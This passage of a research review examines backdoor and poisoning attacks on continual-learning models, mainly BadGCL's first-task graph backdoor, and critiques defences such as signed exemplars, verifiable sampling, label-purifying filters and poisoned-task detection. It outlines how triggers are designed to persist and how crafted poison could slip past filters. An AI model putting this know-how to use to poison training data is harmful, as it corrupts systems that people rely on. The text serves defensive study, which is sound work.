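But pruning doesn't change a graph's label. A graph that loses its trigger but keeps a false label looks like an ordinary molecule with the wrong label. Replaying it would teach the model to misclassify ordinary molecules, an effect Kang and colleagues exploited in generative replay. Pruning in PSCGL could therefore make a backdoor attack cause forgetting instead.

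There would be few such graphs. One of the two datasets, Enzymes, has 600 graphs in six classes, with 80 training graphs per class. An attacker who poisons 10% of a two-class task would alter 16 graphs. About eight of these come from the other class and so receive a false label. The target class then has about 88 graphs, and about one of its ten stored graphs would have a false label.

Pruning also happens after the model has trained on the task's complete poisoned graphs for 50 epochs. It can clean what the model replays later, but it cannot undo what the model has already learned.

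### BadGCL: a backdoor from the first task

*BadGCL* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) studies an attacker who can change the training data, the loss and the model's parameters, but only during the first task. All later tasks use clean data. The paper's introduction describes the attacker as merely poisoning early data, but the attack also hands over a modified model, which requires a much more powerful attacker.

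The trigger is a small group of artificial nodes that attaches to the node the attacker wants misclassified. The attack works in three stages:

1. Train the model normally on the first task.
2. Hold the model fixed and design a trigger that makes it give the target label.
3. Train the model briefly on clean and triggered nodes together, so that it learns the trigger and stays accurate otherwise.

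The method differs from others by adding two aims to the second stage. One is to make the trigger shift a node's representation by a similar amount in every round of message passing. An ordinary trigger's effect may vary between rounds. For example, attaching a single node with a feature of 9 to paper A raises A's value by 1.25 after the first round but by only 0.44 after the second.

The other aim is gradient compatibility, the idea behind the P-Trojan attack on language models. The attacker wants learning the backdoor to change the parameters in much the same way as learning the genuine first task, so that a learner that protects the task also protects the backdoor.

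### What the guarantee assumes

Li and colleagues support this argument with a bound. In simplified form, after any number of later tasks,

backdoor loss ≤ clean loss after task 1 + allowed rise in clean loss + starting gap + drift

The clean loss is measured on the first task. The starting gap is the difference between the backdoor loss and the clean loss when the attacker leaves. Drift limits how much that gap can grow, and drift depends on how much the two gradients differ and how far the parameters move.

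Suppose the clean loss is 0.10, the learner lets it rise by 0.10, the starting gap is 0.05 and the drift is 0.10. The backdoor loss is then at most 0.35, which corresponds to a probability of about 70% for the target label. With a drift of 2, the limit is 2.25 and the probability could be as low as 11%, so the bound guarantees almost nothing.

The proof assumes a limit on how much the clean loss can rise, meaning that the learner already limits forgetting of the first task. It then shows that this protection extends to the backdoor. It gives no assurance that the backdoor will persist in a learner that forgets badly.

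Drift is a bigger problem for the theory because it includes the total length of all parameter changes, which keeps growing over 34 later tasks. Li and colleagues expect it to stay small because continual learning limits updates, but replay limits only the loss on stored examples, so the parameters may still move a long way. The paper does not report values for the constants, so readers cannot tell whether the bound is tight enough to matter.

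The attacker also seems unable to control one term in the drift. This term compares the gradient on the clean data with the gradient on the chosen nodes when they have the target label but no trigger. Neither gradient involves the trigger, so changing the trigger cannot affect the term, although Li and colleagues state that their trigger design makes it small.

There is also a problem with the gradient that the trigger is supposed to match. The program measures it after the model has finished learning the first task, when the clean loss is close to its minimum. At an exact minimum the gradient is zero and has no direction to match, so the gradient measured in practice may partly reflect where training happened to stop.

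The design seems to help, whatever the reason. When the attack gave no weight to gradient compatibility, the backdoor persisted poorly on the Amazon product network. Removing the aim of a steady shift between rounds lowered final attack success on CoraFull from 98.7% to 92.5%.

### The results on CoraFull

The main comparison tests PDGNNs in the class-incremental setting on CoraFull, with its 70 classes split into 35 tasks. Li and colleagues gave every attack access to only the first task. The middle column is calculated from their accuracy and forgetting scores.

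| Attack | Final accuracy | Average accuracy just after learning each task | Final attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78.1% | 83% | – |
| BadGCL | 77.9% | 83% | 98.7% |
| P-Trojan, adapted to graphs | 58.7% | 88% | 67.9% |
| Latent attack of Guo and colleagues, adapted | 39.3% | 90% | 3.0% |
| Eight older graph backdoors | 13.8% to 18.8% | 79% to 81% | 3.0% to 3.1% |

BadGCL left accuracy almost unchanged, so an operator monitoring accuracy would not have noticed the attack. In the class-incremental tests, across four datasets and two replay learners (PDGNNs and CaT), final attack success was between 94% and 99.9%, and accuracy stayed within three points of the clean run. When Li and colleagues shuffled all the tasks on the Reddit dataset, so that the attacker poisoned a different one each time, attack success averaged 93%.

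The results for the older attacks are much harder to believe. These attacks poison one task in 35, so forgetting that task completely would lower average accuracy by only 2.9 points, but it fell by about 60. The models learned the later, clean tasks to an accuracy of about 80% and then forgot most of them, even though they were replaying examples of those tasks.

Li and colleagues put this down to damage that the older attacks do to the system during poisoning, but they do not isolate the cause. A damaged starting point seems an unlikely explanation. If PDGNNs had their usual limit of 400 nodes per class, the memory would have kept nearly all the CoraFull training data, and the learner would have gone through almost the full dataset again with each new task. That should repair most damage from the first task. (Li and colleagues do not state the memory size or the share of nodes they poisoned.)

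On OGB-Arxiv, the older attacks left accuracies between 1.8% and 6.4%. Random guessing among the 40 classes would score 2.5%, and Zhang and Chen measured 4.9% for a learner with no protection against forgetting, so the attacked learners performed as if replay had been switched off. The cause could be different training settings or a fault in the adapted code rather than the attacks themselves. Running each older attack's code with no poisoned nodes would test this.

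### Forgotten backdoors or forgotten classes

This collapse also means that the 3% success rate can't show whether the trigger still has an effect. The target label belongs to the first task, and a model that has forgotten that task rarely gives the label to anything, so the attack fails even if the trigger still has an effect.

Li and colleagues' definition of attack success supports the same conclusion. They test triggered nodes from the first task, which has two classes, one of them the target. The definition does not exclude nodes that already belong to the target class. If the test included them, a model with no backdoor could score around 40% in the class-incremental setting by classifying them correctly. A score of 3% would then mean that the model no longer recognised even genuine members of the class.

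In the task-incremental setting, where the model only chooses between the two classes, a model without a backdoor would score about 50%. The eight older attacks ended between 50% and 55% on CoraFull, so their backdoors had probably disappeared. BadGCL ended at 99.5%, so its backdoor lasted, but comparing that score with 3% exaggerates how much more durable it is than the others.

### The part the memory plays

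Li and colleagues conclude that mechanisms for preserving old knowledge also preserve the backdoor. Their tests on learners without a replay memory support this. With SSRM, which limits changes in the network's representations, attack success remained at 97.9% on CoraFull in the task-incremental setting. TPP keeps the network fixed and learns a separate small prompt for each task, so later training does not change the part that holds the backdoor. Attack success stayed at 100%.

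For the replay learners, the cause is less clear. The later tasks were clean, but Li and colleagues do not state whether any triggered nodes from the first task entered the memory. If one did, PDGNNs would store its embedding, altered by the trigger, with the false label, and every replay would teach the backdoor again. Replacing the first task's stored nodes with clean ones before the second task would show whether stored triggered nodes were the cause.

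Another experiment has a similar ambiguity. On OGB-Arxiv, Li and colleagues replaced the 5th, 10th or 15th task with a repeat of the first, and attack success rose each time. They describe this as a harmless revisit that strengthens the backdoor, but they also call the repeated task "the poisoned first task". If the repeat included the triggered nodes, the model was learning the backdoor a second time.

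BadGCL therefore attacks early training and does not measure what someone could do by editing a stored graph. To measure that, an experimenter could leave the first task clean and alter the memory between tasks. The experimenter could give ER-GNN, SEM and PDGNNs the same storage budget, change equal numbers of features, links, labels or embeddings, and compare accuracy on old classes. Based on the arithmetic in the four papers, false labels should hurt all three, altered links should hurt only SEM, and overwriting one embedding should do more harm than altering one neighbour.

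## How can tampering be detected or limited?

Cryptographic checks can reliably catch edits to stored exemplars, and they could probably catch a biased sampler too, but they don't catch examples that arrive already poisoned. Researchers have built statistical filters for those, tested mainly on random labelling errors and a few known backdoors. None of the tests below involves an attacker who designed the poison to get past the filter.

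The table matches each defence to the level of access it addresses.

| Defence | Access it addresses | What it can catch | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed exemplars | Writing to the memory | Edits made after admission | Examples that arrived poisoned |
| Signed list of the whole memory in an append-only log | Writing to the memory | Deleted, duplicated or restored exemplars | Bad examples that the system admitted normally |
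| Verifiable sampling | Controlling the sampler | A biased choice of exemplars | Bad exemplars chosen fairly |
| Memory purification | Supplying training data | Labels that clash with the images | Poison with true labels or a consistent pattern |
| Poisoned-task detection | Supplying a whole task | Unusually large changes in the model | Small doses |
| Tests on trusted data | Any, if the harm affects the test inputs | Lost accuracy on old classes | Backdoors with unknown triggers |

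Nothing in the table stops an attacker who controls training itself, because that attacker can switch the checks off. Someone else would have to test the finished model.

### Signing a stored exemplar

A hash function turns any file into a short string, 32 bytes in the common SHA-256 standard. Changing a single pixel of an image produces a completely different string. A hash alone gives little protection, since anyone who can edit an exemplar can probably also replace the hash stored beside it. The system therefore signs the hash with a secret key. A matching public key lets other programs check the signature but not create new ones.

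Suppose an intrusion detector admits a hostile flow to its memory.

1. The admission program combines the flow's features, label and task number into one record and computes its hash.
2. It signs the hash with a key held on a separate machine, and stores the signature with the exemplar.
3. An intruder later changes the label to "benign".
4. When the sampler picks this exemplar, the training program hashes the record again. The new hash does not match the signature, so the program rejects the exemplar and raises an alarm.

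This check would have stopped both attacks that Ariffin and colleagues tested, because both alter exemplars that are already stored. It would not stop an attacker who puts the same flow into the training data with the label "benign". The admission program would sign the false label like any other, and the check would pass at every replay because it verifies only that the record has not changed since admission.

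The record has to include everything the learner uses, so for DER++ it must include the stored logits as well as the label. The same method works for importance scores, old parameter values and graph embeddings. It is especially useful for embeddings, because an operator has nothing else to compare an overwritten embedding with.

If the system signs each exemplar separately, an intruder could still delete every exemplar of one class, fill the memory with copies of a single image, or restore last month's version without invalidating any signatures. To detect such changes, the system can sign a numbered list of all the exemplars' hashes after each update and add it to an append-only log. Each log entry contains the hash of the one before, so changing an old entry breaks every later link. Someone outside the system has to keep a copy of the latest entry, or an intruder could rewrite the whole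 log. For 500 CIFAR-10 images, the hashes take 16 kilobytes, about 1% of the space the images take.

Ariffin and colleagues suggest that an attacker who knows the detector uses replay could also remove useful exemplars without breaking in, by crafting traffic that pushes them out of the memory. The log would record only ordinary updates. They recommend protecting the memory's integrity, auditing its contents for anomalies and periodically rechecking the stored labels, but they did not test any of these defences.

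### Checking what the sampler chose

Sharshar and colleagues propose attested index selection, cryptographic logging and randomness beacons as defences against their Amnesia attack, but leave all three to future work. A randomness beacon is a public service that publishes unpredictable numbers at regular intervals.

After each task, the system could log the signed list of exemplars and wait for the next beacon number. The sampler would combine that number with the training step number to seed a standard random generator, which picks the exemplars. Anyone with the log could then repeat the draw and see which 50 of the 500 exemplars the learner should have replayed. An auditor could check just a random sample of steps. If the sampler picked the wrong exemplars on 5% of steps, checking 100 steps at random would reveal this with a probability of 99.4%.

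A compromised system could still log the correct draw of exemplars but train on different ones. Attestation addresses this by having secure hardware sign a statement of which program ran. Prioritised replay would be harder to verify because its choice of exemplars also depends on recorded losses, which an attacker might falsify.

Counting how often the learner replays each exemplar takes less computation. In the worked example with 500 exemplars, untampered sampling replays each one about 157 times per task, with a standard deviation of 12. An exemplar that was never replayed would stand out, even if the mix of classes looked normal. The audits that Amnesia was designed to pass check only the class mix and the total amount of replay.

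### Filtering out false labels

*Continual Learning on Noisy Data Streams via Self-Purified Replay* (Kim, Jeong and colleagues, 2021) describes a method for detecting images that do not resemble others with the same label. The method, Self-Purified Replay, first collects incoming examples in a temporary store. A network then learns features from these images without their labels, by learning to match two altered versions of the same image.

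For each label, the program links the images that carry it, giving more weight to links between similar images. It scores each image by its eigenvector centrality, which is high when the image has strong links to other high-scoring images. Suppose three images of cats and one of a dog are all labeled "cat", with a similarity of 0.8 between any two cats and 0.2 between the dog and each cat. The dog's score is then 36% of a cat's. The program converts the scores into probabilities that each label is correct, repeats the process with random subsets of the links to reduce chance errors, and adds the images whose labels are most likely to be correct to the replay memory.

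PuriDivER relies mainly on the model's loss. In the method of Bang, Koh and colleagues (2022), in *Online Continual Learning on a Contaminated Data Stream with Blurry Task Boundaries*, each example gets the score

(1 − *α*) × loss + *α* × average similarity to stored examples with the same label

When a new example arrives at a full memory, the program discards the example with the highest score. The score's similarity term helps keep the stored examples varied. The weight *α* is at most 0.5 and falls when the average loss is high.

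Some false labels still get in, so PuriDivER also sorts the memory before training on it. It trains on low-loss exemplars with their stored labels. If an exemplar has a high loss but the model's prediction for it is confident, PuriDivER blends the stored label with that prediction. It ignores the labels of the rest and trains the model only to make consistent predictions for altered versions of each image.

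Both teams tested on CIFAR-10 with 500 exemplars. They changed labels either to a random other class or to a particular similar class, as with cats and dogs. The figures in brackets are for ordinary reservoir replay in the same test.

| False labels in the data | Self-Purified Replay | PuriDivER |
|---|---|---|
| 20%, random | 43.9% (19.6%) | 61.3% (54.5%) |
| 40%, random | 43.0% (18.5%) | 59.2% (39.2%) |
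| 60%, random | 40.0% (16.8%) | 52.4% (28.7%) |
| 20%, similar classes | 44.5% (28.9%) | 61.6% (53.6%) |
| 40%, similar classes | 43.9% (25.2%) | 47.1% (40.0%) |

Both methods beat ordinary replay at every noise rate tested, but their results are not directly comparable because PuriDivER's test was easier, with no new classes arriving after the first task.

Only part of Self-Purified Replay's gain comes from its filter. With 20% random noise, learning features without labels reached 40.1% on its own, and the filter added about four points. With 60% noise, the filter added almost 18 points. It removed 75.5% of the false labels at 20% noise and 54.3% at 60% noise, so many false labels remain in the memory when the stream is heavily contaminated.

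### Why random errors are an easy test

When labels are wrong at random, the few dogs, ships and frogs labelled "cat" do not resemble one another, so the real cats form the largest group. An attacker can choose false examples that are similar enough to form their own group. If the earlier example had four dogs instead of one, with a similarity of 0.8 to each other, each real cat would score only two thirds as much as each dog, and the filter would favour the dogs.

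The attacker may not need many images to do this, because the filter works on one batch at a time. Kim and colleagues used a temporary store of 500 images for CIFAR-10. Suppose 170 similar dogs labeled "cat" arrived together, and the other 330 images were genuine and split equally between the task's two classes. The dogs would outnumber the 165 real cats in the store but make up only 1.7% of a task of 10,000 images.

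A filter based on loss has a different weakness. A model cannot easily learn random errors, so their loss stays high, but it may quickly learn that a particular trigger means "cat". The following invented exemplars all have the label "cat", with *α* at 0.25:

| Exemplar | Loss | Similarity | PuriDivER score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary cat | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.38 |
| Cat seen from behind | 1.5 | 0.3 | 1.20 |
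| Dog | 3.0 | 0.2 | 2.30 |
| Dog with a trigger the model has learned | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.13 |

The ordinary mislabelled dog goes first, as intended, but the dog with the trigger stays longest.

Mislabelling examples as a similar class is slightly closer to a deliberate attack than random mislabelling is, and defences have had mixed results against it. At a noise rate of 40%, PuriDivER's accuracy was 12 points lower when the false labels came from similar classes than when they were random, and the best combination of older methods was almost as accurate (46.9%). Self-Purified Replay also removed fewer false labels on CIFAR-10 when the classes were similar, though its accuracy hardly changed. On handwritten digits, it removed at least 93% of false labels in every test.

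Neither method checks for correctly labeled poison, such as the altered images in Li and Ditzler's attacks. Both would also work poorly if every label in the memory were false, because they rely on finding a group of correct examples.

### What filters throw away

In the table of cats, the filter would discard the cat seen from behind before the ordinary one. An unusual photograph, like a mislabelled one, has a high loss because the model gives its label a low probability. Losing unusual images makes the memory less varied, and rare kinds of examples may disappear altogether.

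Filtering can lower performance. On WebVision, a set of web images with real labelling errors, Self-Purified Replay scored 40.0% with its filter and 48.0% without it. Kim and colleagues suggest that the filter may have picked the wrong groups in abstract classes such as "Spiral" and "Cinema".

Bang and colleagues found that the best weighting of loss and similarity in the score depends on the amount of noise. With 60% random noise, accuracy was 51.6% when the score was based almost entirely on loss (*α* = 0.1) and 47.1% when the two were weighted equally. With 20% noise, equal weighting did better, with 60.5% accuracy compared with 57.4% for the mostly loss-based score. An attacker who poisons only 1% of the data might therefore reduce overall accuracy less than a strict filter would. The filter could still be worthwhile if it stopped a backdoor, but neither team tested that.

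### Poisoning one whole task

An attacker can also leave the labels alone and degrade the images. Pawlak, Twardowski and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing the Devastating Effects of Single-Task Data Poisoning in Exemplar-Free Continual Learning*, studied someone who supplies the data for a single task and has no access to the model or to other tasks. (The conference version came out in a 2026 proceedings volume.)

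The attacker applies an ordinary image effect, Gaussian blur in the results below. One version blurs every class in the task. Another blurs half of the classes, so the model can learn to tell the blurred classes from the others by sharpness instead of shape.

Most of the tests used learners without exemplars, including EWC and LwF (Learning without Forgetting). LwF trains the model to keep its outputs on new images close to those of the previous model. The table shows final accuracy in percent. The attacker poisoned the third of five tasks on CIFAR-10 and the fourth of six on Tiny-ImageNet.

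| Learner and attack | Earlier tasks | Poisoned task | Later tasks | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LwF on CIFAR-10, no attack | 62.3 | 50.2 | 63.9 | 60.5 |
| All classes blurred | 59.1 | 39.9 | 65.4 | 57.8 |
| Half of classes blurred | 43.8 | 41.9 | 50.2 | 46.0 |
| LwF on Tiny-ImageNet, no attack | 23.0 | 47.3 | 65.9 | 41.3 |
| All classes blurred | 12.5 | 23.3 | 58.6 | 29.7 |
| Half of classes blurred | 17.5 | 33.9 | 62.0 | 35.1 |
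| Replay on CIFAR-10, no attack | 73.9 | 74.8 | 86.4 | 79.1 |
| All classes blurred | 74.7 | 0.0 | 86.9 | 64.6 |

With LwF, one bad task also harmed tasks the attacker never touched, which did not happen when a model trained on all the data at once. The damage to earlier tasks makes sense because LwF preserves the old classes using only the new images, and blurred images are probably a poor substitute for the old ones. EWC's overall accuracy changed by less than four points, but it had little accuracy to lose on CIFAR-10, where it scored only 18.2% without an attack.

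The replay learner had 2,000 exemplars, and those from earlier tasks were all clean. These clean exemplars confined the damage to the poisoned task, but accuracy on that task fell to zero, compared with 39.9% for LwF. The replay learner trained on sharp images of every other class alongside the blurred ones, so it may have learned that any sharp image belongs to another class. The memory also kept blurred exemplars from the poisoned task, and replaying them later would have reinforced this mistake.

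The attack requires altering almost every image in the classes it targets. In the version that blurs half of the classes, altering 80% of their images was much less effective than altering all of them. Anyone who looks at the images would notice the blurring, but accuracy may not reveal it. If the operator sets aside part of the new data for validation, those images are blurred too, and the model does reasonably well on them.

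### Detecting a bad task and rolling it back

Pawlak and colleagues also propose a defence:

1. Save the model before training on the new task.
2. Train on the task, then run its images through both the old and new versions of the model and average the activations in each layer.
3. Measure the distance between the two averages at each layer, and keep a running total from the first layer to the last.
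4. If the total rises more steeply than it did for an early task assumed to be clean, return to the saved model and skip the task.

For example, the running total for distances of 1, 1, 2 and 2 rises from 1 to 6, whereas the total for distances of 1, 2, 4 and 5 rises from 1 to 12. The paper calls this comparing task vectors. That term usually refers to differences between parameters, but the published algorithm compares activations.

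With the simplest threshold, the check caught 80% of the attacks that blurred every class and 60% of those that blurred half the classes, and wrongly flagged about 2% of clean tasks. The paper describes the test set as 92% clean, but the reported rates fit 45 clean tasks and 20 poisoned ones, or 69% clean. With only 20 poisoned tasks, the true detection rate for the attack that blurred half the classes could plausibly be from about 36% to 81%.

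False alarms matter more when attacks are rare. If ten tasks in 1,000 were poisoned by blurring half the classes, the check would catch about six and wrongly flag about 22 clean ones. Automatic rollback would then discard far more clean tasks than poisoned ones, so a person should probably review each alarm. An attacker could also set off alarms on purpose to stop the model from learning.

Weaker blur should be harder to detect, though it also does less harm. Hu and Duan's check for poisoned tasks likewise returns to an earlier model, and it has a proof for simple linear problems.

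### A separate expert for each task

Dynamic expansion prevents forgetting by giving each new task its own small set of parameters, called an expert, and freezing those parameters after training. Freezing could also preserve a backdoor, so *Robust Dynamic Expansion for Continual Learning under Backdoor Attacks* (Lin, Ye and colleagues, 2026) filters each task's data before the new expert learns from it. All the experts share a large image model, which stays frozen.

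1. **Purification.** The program divides each class into two groups according to the shared model's features. It marks the more compact group as suspicious, because images with the same trigger may lie close together. It leaves a class undivided if the groups are similar in size and the class is not unusually large.
2. **Warm-up.** The new expert trains on the remaining images for five epochs.
3. **Recovery.** The most confident expert suggests a new label for each suspicious image. The program accepts it if the image's gradient points in nearly the same direction as the gradient for a typical image of that class. The new expert then trains for one more epoch on the accepted images and the others together.
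4. **Routing.** At test time, the program sends each image to the expert with the closest class average.

Step 3 compares gradients only for the classifier weights of the suggested class. Each gradient equals (*p* − 1) × *h*, where *p* is the predicted probability of that class and *h* is the list of features entering the classifier. Since *p* − 1 is negative, the gradient always points in the opposite direction from *h*. Comparing the directions of two gradients therefore gives the same result as comparing the directions of the two feature lists.

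Lin and colleagues tested three backdoors, poisoning 5% of every task's data for each. BadNets uses a small white square. Guo and colleagues' latent attack targets stable neurons. CBACL blends a faint pattern into the image and pulls the features of poisoned images close together. Each cell shows accuracy on clean images, then attack success.

| Dataset | No attack | BadNets | Latent attack | CBACL |
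|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 99.3% | 99.1%, 0.37% | 99.0%, 0.31% | 99.2%, 0.51% |
| CIFAR-100 | 93.2% | 90.9%, 0.07% | 92.2%, 0.12% | 91.5%, 0.45% |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 93.5% | 91.2%, 0.15% | 92.1%, 1.20% | 91.8%, 0.50% |

These results come from a single random seed. Some of the accuracy has little to do with security, because the shared model was pretrained on ImageNet, the source of the Tiny-ImageNet pictures, and the method trained for six epochs per task while the others were set to train for one. On CIFAR-100, ER-ACE and GEM, two ordinary replay learners with no backdoor defence, kept BadNets' success rate below 3%, so a low rate alone does not show that a defence works.

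The clearest evidence for the defence comes from comparing results with and without its filtering. Over three seeds on CIFAR-100, the expanding model without any filtering reached 89.9% accuracy, and BadNets succeeded 27.5% of the time. With the full defence, accuracy was 91.2% and BadNets succeeded 0.08% of the time.

The value of the recovery step is less certain. In the same three-seed test, accuracy was 91.4% without recovery, so recovery did not improve it. In a separate test that added the parts one at a time, accuracy rose from 61.8% after purification and warm-up to 90.7% once recovery was added. Lin and colleagues attribute the initial losses to filtering out difficult but harmless images. They do not explain why the two tests disagree.

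The purification rule could discard too much, because it removes the more compact group even if that group is larger. Suppose 70% of a class's images are similar photographs of sailing boats and the other 30% show many kinds of ships. The program could mark all the sailing boats as suspicious, although nobody had tampered with them.

Each expert adds about half a million parameters, so ten tasks raise the total from 86.2 million to 91.1 million. The system stores no old images, but it keeps experts, class averages and reference gradients. An intruder could alter these, so they would also need signatures.

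Lin and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't test their defence against attackers who adapt to it. An attacker who varied the trigger from image to image might spread out the poisoned features and avoid forming the compact group that the filter looks for. CBACL is designed to make its poisoned features more compact, so it isn't a demanding test of this filter. Signatures have an advantage here, because knowing how they work doesn't help an attacker who lacks the key.

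### Monitoring after each update

The simplest form of monitoring is to measure accuracy separately for each class. This would expose flipped labels even when accuracy on the newest classes remains high. But the operator has to know how much forgetting is normal without an attack, for instance from earlier clean runs. Small changes are also hard to interpret, because for a class with 100 test images and 90% accuracy, the standard error is three percentage points.

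The test images need to come from a trusted source and stay separate from the replay memory, where an attacker may have changed the labels. Storing them leaves less space for replay. Reserving 100 of 500 slots for testing leaves 400 for replay and, with ten classes, provides only ten test images per class. Some operators may not keep old data at all, for privacy reasons. Even a perfect set of clean test images would not reveal a backdoor like the one in the intrusion detector.

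To look for backdoors, an operator can add possible triggers to clean inputs and check whether the predictions all change to the same class. This test finds only the triggers the operator tries. A 3 × 3 square of black or white pixels has 512 possible patterns and fits into a CIFAR-10 image in 900 positions, which makes 460,800 combinations. A program can test that many, but triggers may also be larger, coloured, faint or different for every image. In network traffic, the trigger may be a pattern of delays.

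If a test reveals tampering, the operator can roll back the model to an earlier version. The operator must also roll back the memory and any importance scores, or the next update will poison the model again. The operator can use the log of signed lists to find when an intruder first changed the memory, but not when poison entered through the training data.

Rolling back also discards everything the model has learned since the safe version was saved. In the example with five CIFAR-10 tasks, suppose the operator finds after the last task that someone altered the memory just after the second. The safe version was trained on only the first two tasks. If the original data are gone, only 100 exemplars remain from each later task's 10,000 images, and the operator has to check those before using them. For a backdoor like BadGCL, which an attacker plants during the first task, the only safe version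 is the one from before training began.
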